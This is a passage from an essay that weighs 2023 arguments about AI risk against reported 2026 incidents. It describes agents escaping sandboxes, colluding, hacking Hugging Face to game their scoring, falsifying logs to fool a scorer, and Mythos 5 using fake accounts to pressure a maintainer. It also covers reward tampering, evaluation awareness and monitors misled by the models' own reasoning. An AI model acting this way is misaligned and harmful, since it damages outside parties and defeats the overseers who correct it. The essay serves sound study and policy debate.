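Bengio argues that with stakes this high, people need "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Ball puts a high burden of proof on anyone who wants companies to get permission before releasing AI. They can both be right, because Bengio is talking about when to stop worrying and Ball about when to restrict companies. A precaution is worth taking when

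reduction in risk × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

Suppose the harm is 10,000 units. A research programme that costs 1 unit is worth it if it cuts the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, while a long moratorium that costs 500 units has to cut it by more than 5 points. Nobody knows the real values, as Narayanan and Kapoor would object, but the comparison shows why weak evidence can justify research without justifying a moratorium. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they apply a similar scale, asking for stronger justification when a government acts before any harm has occurred, restricts companies that are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

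Without some limit, "too late once it's obvious" could justify alarm about anything. Someone could claim that radio signals from Earth will attract aliens whose hostility will be clear only when they arrive, and no observation today would refute it. The problem is worse when the stakes are large. Anyone can assign a one-in-a-million chance to an invented catastrophe, and a commenter on Byrnes's post calculated that even that small a chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

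The AI version is better than this if people can check its steps now. Researchers can test whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them, and anyone can see whether companies slow down when they find problems. Those who make the argument should also say what would reassure them, because someone who treats bad test results as proof of danger and good ones as proof of deception is no longer using evidence. They might, for example, be reassured by a method that reliably finds hidden goals in models that researchers have trained to conceal them.

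Ball has shown that a sceptic can name a warning sign in advance and act on it when it comes. LeCun did not name one when Griffiths gave him the chance. In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, because he saw no clear path from the models of the time to biological or cyber attacks. But he said a model with deliberate, step-by-step reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI then released one, o1, and the following year he supported a narrower bill, SB 53.

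Tegmark wants AI companies to have to show that their systems are safe, as builders of nuclear reactors must show that they expect less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators ask for specific facts about an aircraft's parts instead of proof that it won't crash. Engineers can calculate a reactor's risk because they know a lot about how reactors fail. Nobody can yet do the same for superhuman AI, so in practice Tegmark's rule would forbid it for now. He accepts that, and said he would rather wait 20 years than get it wrong.

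### What can people do before the machine exists?

LeCun's turbojet comparison is right about part of the safety work. Nobody can check the guardrails of an AI design that its inventor hasn't finished, just as nobody in 1930 could have tested the blades of an engine that didn't exist. Ball likewise told Tegmark that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system, in a constrained setting, to find out whether it is safe. Ball also warned that early rules can lock in mistakes. He said American drug regulators test medicines on large groups because they once thought of each disease as a single thing, which makes it hard to approve treatments tailored to one patient.

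But much of the work doesn't depend on the design. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, starts from the same premise and concludes that governments can't wait for the technology to arrive. Researchers can also use existing systems to study deception and ways of interpreting models, though some of what they learn may not carry over to a new design.

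Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of the case for alarm, but they propose many measures to start now. They call their approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It includes funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and building early warning systems. They describe these as "no regret" policies, worth having whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

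Resilience is a good answer to harm that people can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, but a poor one to a loss of control, after which they may not be able to recover. As part of resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing powerful models openly, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also disputes their claim that people can rely on controlling AI without making its goals match their own.

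Resilience also takes time to build. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's efforts so far "underwhelming" and say they have yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support. They also estimate that restricting the most advanced models delays wide access to similar abilities by a few months at most. That leaves governments little time to prepare.

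Ball expected general safety standards for AI to emerge gradually, over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball answered, "maybe, yes." Ball could accept this because he uses "superintelligence" for systems that might beat people at mathematics, law and coding without threatening anyone. Tegmark meant a system that could take over the world, and said that if a company released one, it would be "too late to regulate it then".

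## Do warning signs come early, and do people act on them?

The speakers in Toronto had to argue about machines that nobody had built. By late 2026 there was better evidence. AI agents (models that use computer tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into several organisations' systems, and investigators had published detailed accounts.

### Faults that people could still correct

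In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and around 700 of the agents joined the attack.

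Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the shared message board took part.

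OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another stopped once it realised its target was real. That may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when researchers reran the episode.

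These were warning shots, meaning harmful but recoverable incidents that reveal a larger danger. They support LeCun's expectation that faults will show up along the way. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the developers could still retrain or withdraw their models.

These incidents fit the rest of LeCun's plan less well. He expected the early mistakes to come from a mouse-level system in a sandbox, but these came from some of the most capable models in the world, and the sandboxes failed to contain them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The attack on Hugging Face faded partly because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't know why they stopped.

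Some signs had come much earlier. OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, two months before the break-in. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January. A search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed it, and staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

Such events are rare, so they can appear early in a computer's logs without anyone noticing. The first three incidents that Anthropic found involved six of those 141,000 runs, so a random check of 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

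Recoverable incidents also can't prove that a warning will precede the first unrecoverable one. People can investigate only the failures they discover and survive, so until a disaster happened, the record would contain only recoverable failures, whichever side was right. Any future disaster would now follow the incidents of 2026, but nobody knows whether it would resemble them closely enough for their lessons to help.

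One difference could be concealment. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the agents METR studied succeeded in places. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, though METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Agents that set out to fool their developers might leave much less to find.

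### What safety tests missed

Anthropic had no warning of misconduct this serious from its audits before release, because its staff had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was surprised in the same month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake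 accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but Cyber Daily quotes it as saying the activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet. On a long task, a model works from a running summary of what it has done. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer directly.

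With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt real people.

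A model could therefore pass a safety test made up of questions and still behave badly at work, as in Mitchell's example of the chatbot and the bar exam. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

The AISI researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which they gave a model a hacking exercise with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

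| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which are newer than Mythos 5, attacked much less often, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the drop to better alignment. The newer models also showed more evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, one that checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. The newer models raised it much more often, and models that do so generally don't attack.

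Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because its stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. OpenAI's next two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both had higher attack rates.

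Results also depend heavily on the scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted a delivery in 1% of runs or fewer in AISI's scenarios, but took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's re-creation of its own incident. The tests counted somewhat different things, but a developer who had run only one could still have misjudged how these models behave. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but that result was weak evidence of how models would behave in a hacking exercise.

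Developers can also read the reasoning that models write out as they work, which is how investigators learned much of what they know about these incidents. But this reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written a persuasive argument that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, the staff had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

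METR assessed Anthropic's broader case for safety in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This reassurance will weaken as developers make their models more capable.

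In LeCun's favour, engineers can learn from faults they have seen. Researchers easily reproduced the misconduct once they knew what to look for, and Anthropic has added this kind of exercise to its tests before release. Its new live monitors reliably blocked the behaviour in trials. But the tests were much worse at finding a fault before it had caused an incident.

### From noticing to acting

Developers did act on some warnings, often within weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing it game the training process for rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. After the July incidents it paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training.

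These pauses are the best evidence so far for LeCun's claim that developers would stop if they couldn't make a system safe. But they were short and applied only to particular tests and training tasks, and the companies kept developing stronger models. By October AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra, the successor to one of the models OpenAI had been running when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

People didn't always fix the faults they noticed. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. When it released earlier models, it had also published milder examples of the recklessness and biased reasoning behind its incidents. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical but later rationalized it and fixed prices. People at Anthropic knew about the faults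 but had underestimated how much harm they could do.

To find out where such behaviour comes from, the company's researchers also trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. This counts against LeCun's turbojet comparison, because the researchers learned something about a cause of dangerous behaviour from models they already had.

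Independent investigators have had less time to study what causes these incidents. METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It spent six days at OpenAI and didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks.

Developers have also restricted who can use their most capable models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release. Restricting access guards against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the incidents described here, because all of them happened while developers or their partners were testing models. Bengio and Tegmark's concern about losing control applies as soon as a developer starts running a model, even if the public never gets access.

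Governments took longer to react, in one case because nobody had told them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Officials can't react to a warning that a company hasn't shared, so rules on reporting incidents could shorten the delay even if they didn't make the models safer.

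California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported the state's claim that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A lawsuit may make the next developer more careful, but it responds to harm that has already happened.

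By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the act that month, those measures would have begun around June 2028, almost two years after the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio's comparison with climate change was about this kind of delay.

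Anthropic now says that slowing down within one company isn't enough. It wants governments and the industry to agree on a lawful, verifiable way to pace AI development "as soon as possible". This position is closer to what Tegmark asked for in 2023 than to LeCun's confidence that developers would not build a dangerous system. However, Anthropic is still building AI while it waits for others to agree.

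### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

LeCun bet that autoregressive language models, which write text by predicting each piece from what came before, would disappear within five years, by June 2028. With about 18 months left, he looks very likely to lose. The Claude and GPT models in the 2026 incidents descend from the chatbots he expected people to abandon, and in February 2026 he called such models "incredibly useful", according to Digital Watch.

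At that event he also described them as mostly tools for retrieving information, with exceptions such as writing code and perhaps some mathematics. Those exceptions have become very important. Models can now find and exploit software flaws on their own, work that UK AISI says would take human professionals days. In 2023 LeCun told The Hub that it was hard to get the best AI system to run for an hour without crashing. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours.

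LeCun's judgement that these systems are "intrinsically unsafe" has held up better. He was optimistic because he expected a more controllable design to replace them. Companies have instead kept making the design he distrusted more powerful, so his reason for optimism doesn't apply to the systems they are building.

Mitchell told Griffiths that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in the near future to replace "every aspect" of what people do at work and elsewhere. Taken literally, that is still true. LeCun pointed out in February 2026 that there were still no domestic robots, and people still do a lot of work that AI can't. But AI can become dangerous long before it replaces people at everything.

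Mitchell's picture of AI as a tool without agency has held up less well. In the CAPTCHA story that she rightly corrected in 2023, a person had guided GPT-4. Three years later, in AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented false identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer, without anyone suggesting it. Mitchell could reply that this still doesn't show that the model has desires, but the maintainer would have faced the same fake accounts whether or not it does.

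Her argument that society's many layers of institutions would absorb shocks from AI was stronger. They have done so so far, although they have not yet faced anything close to an existential threat from AI.

Tegmark, who argued against LeCun, told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman AI within two years, or even one. The two years ended in June 2025, and superhuman AI had still not arrived by the end of 2026.
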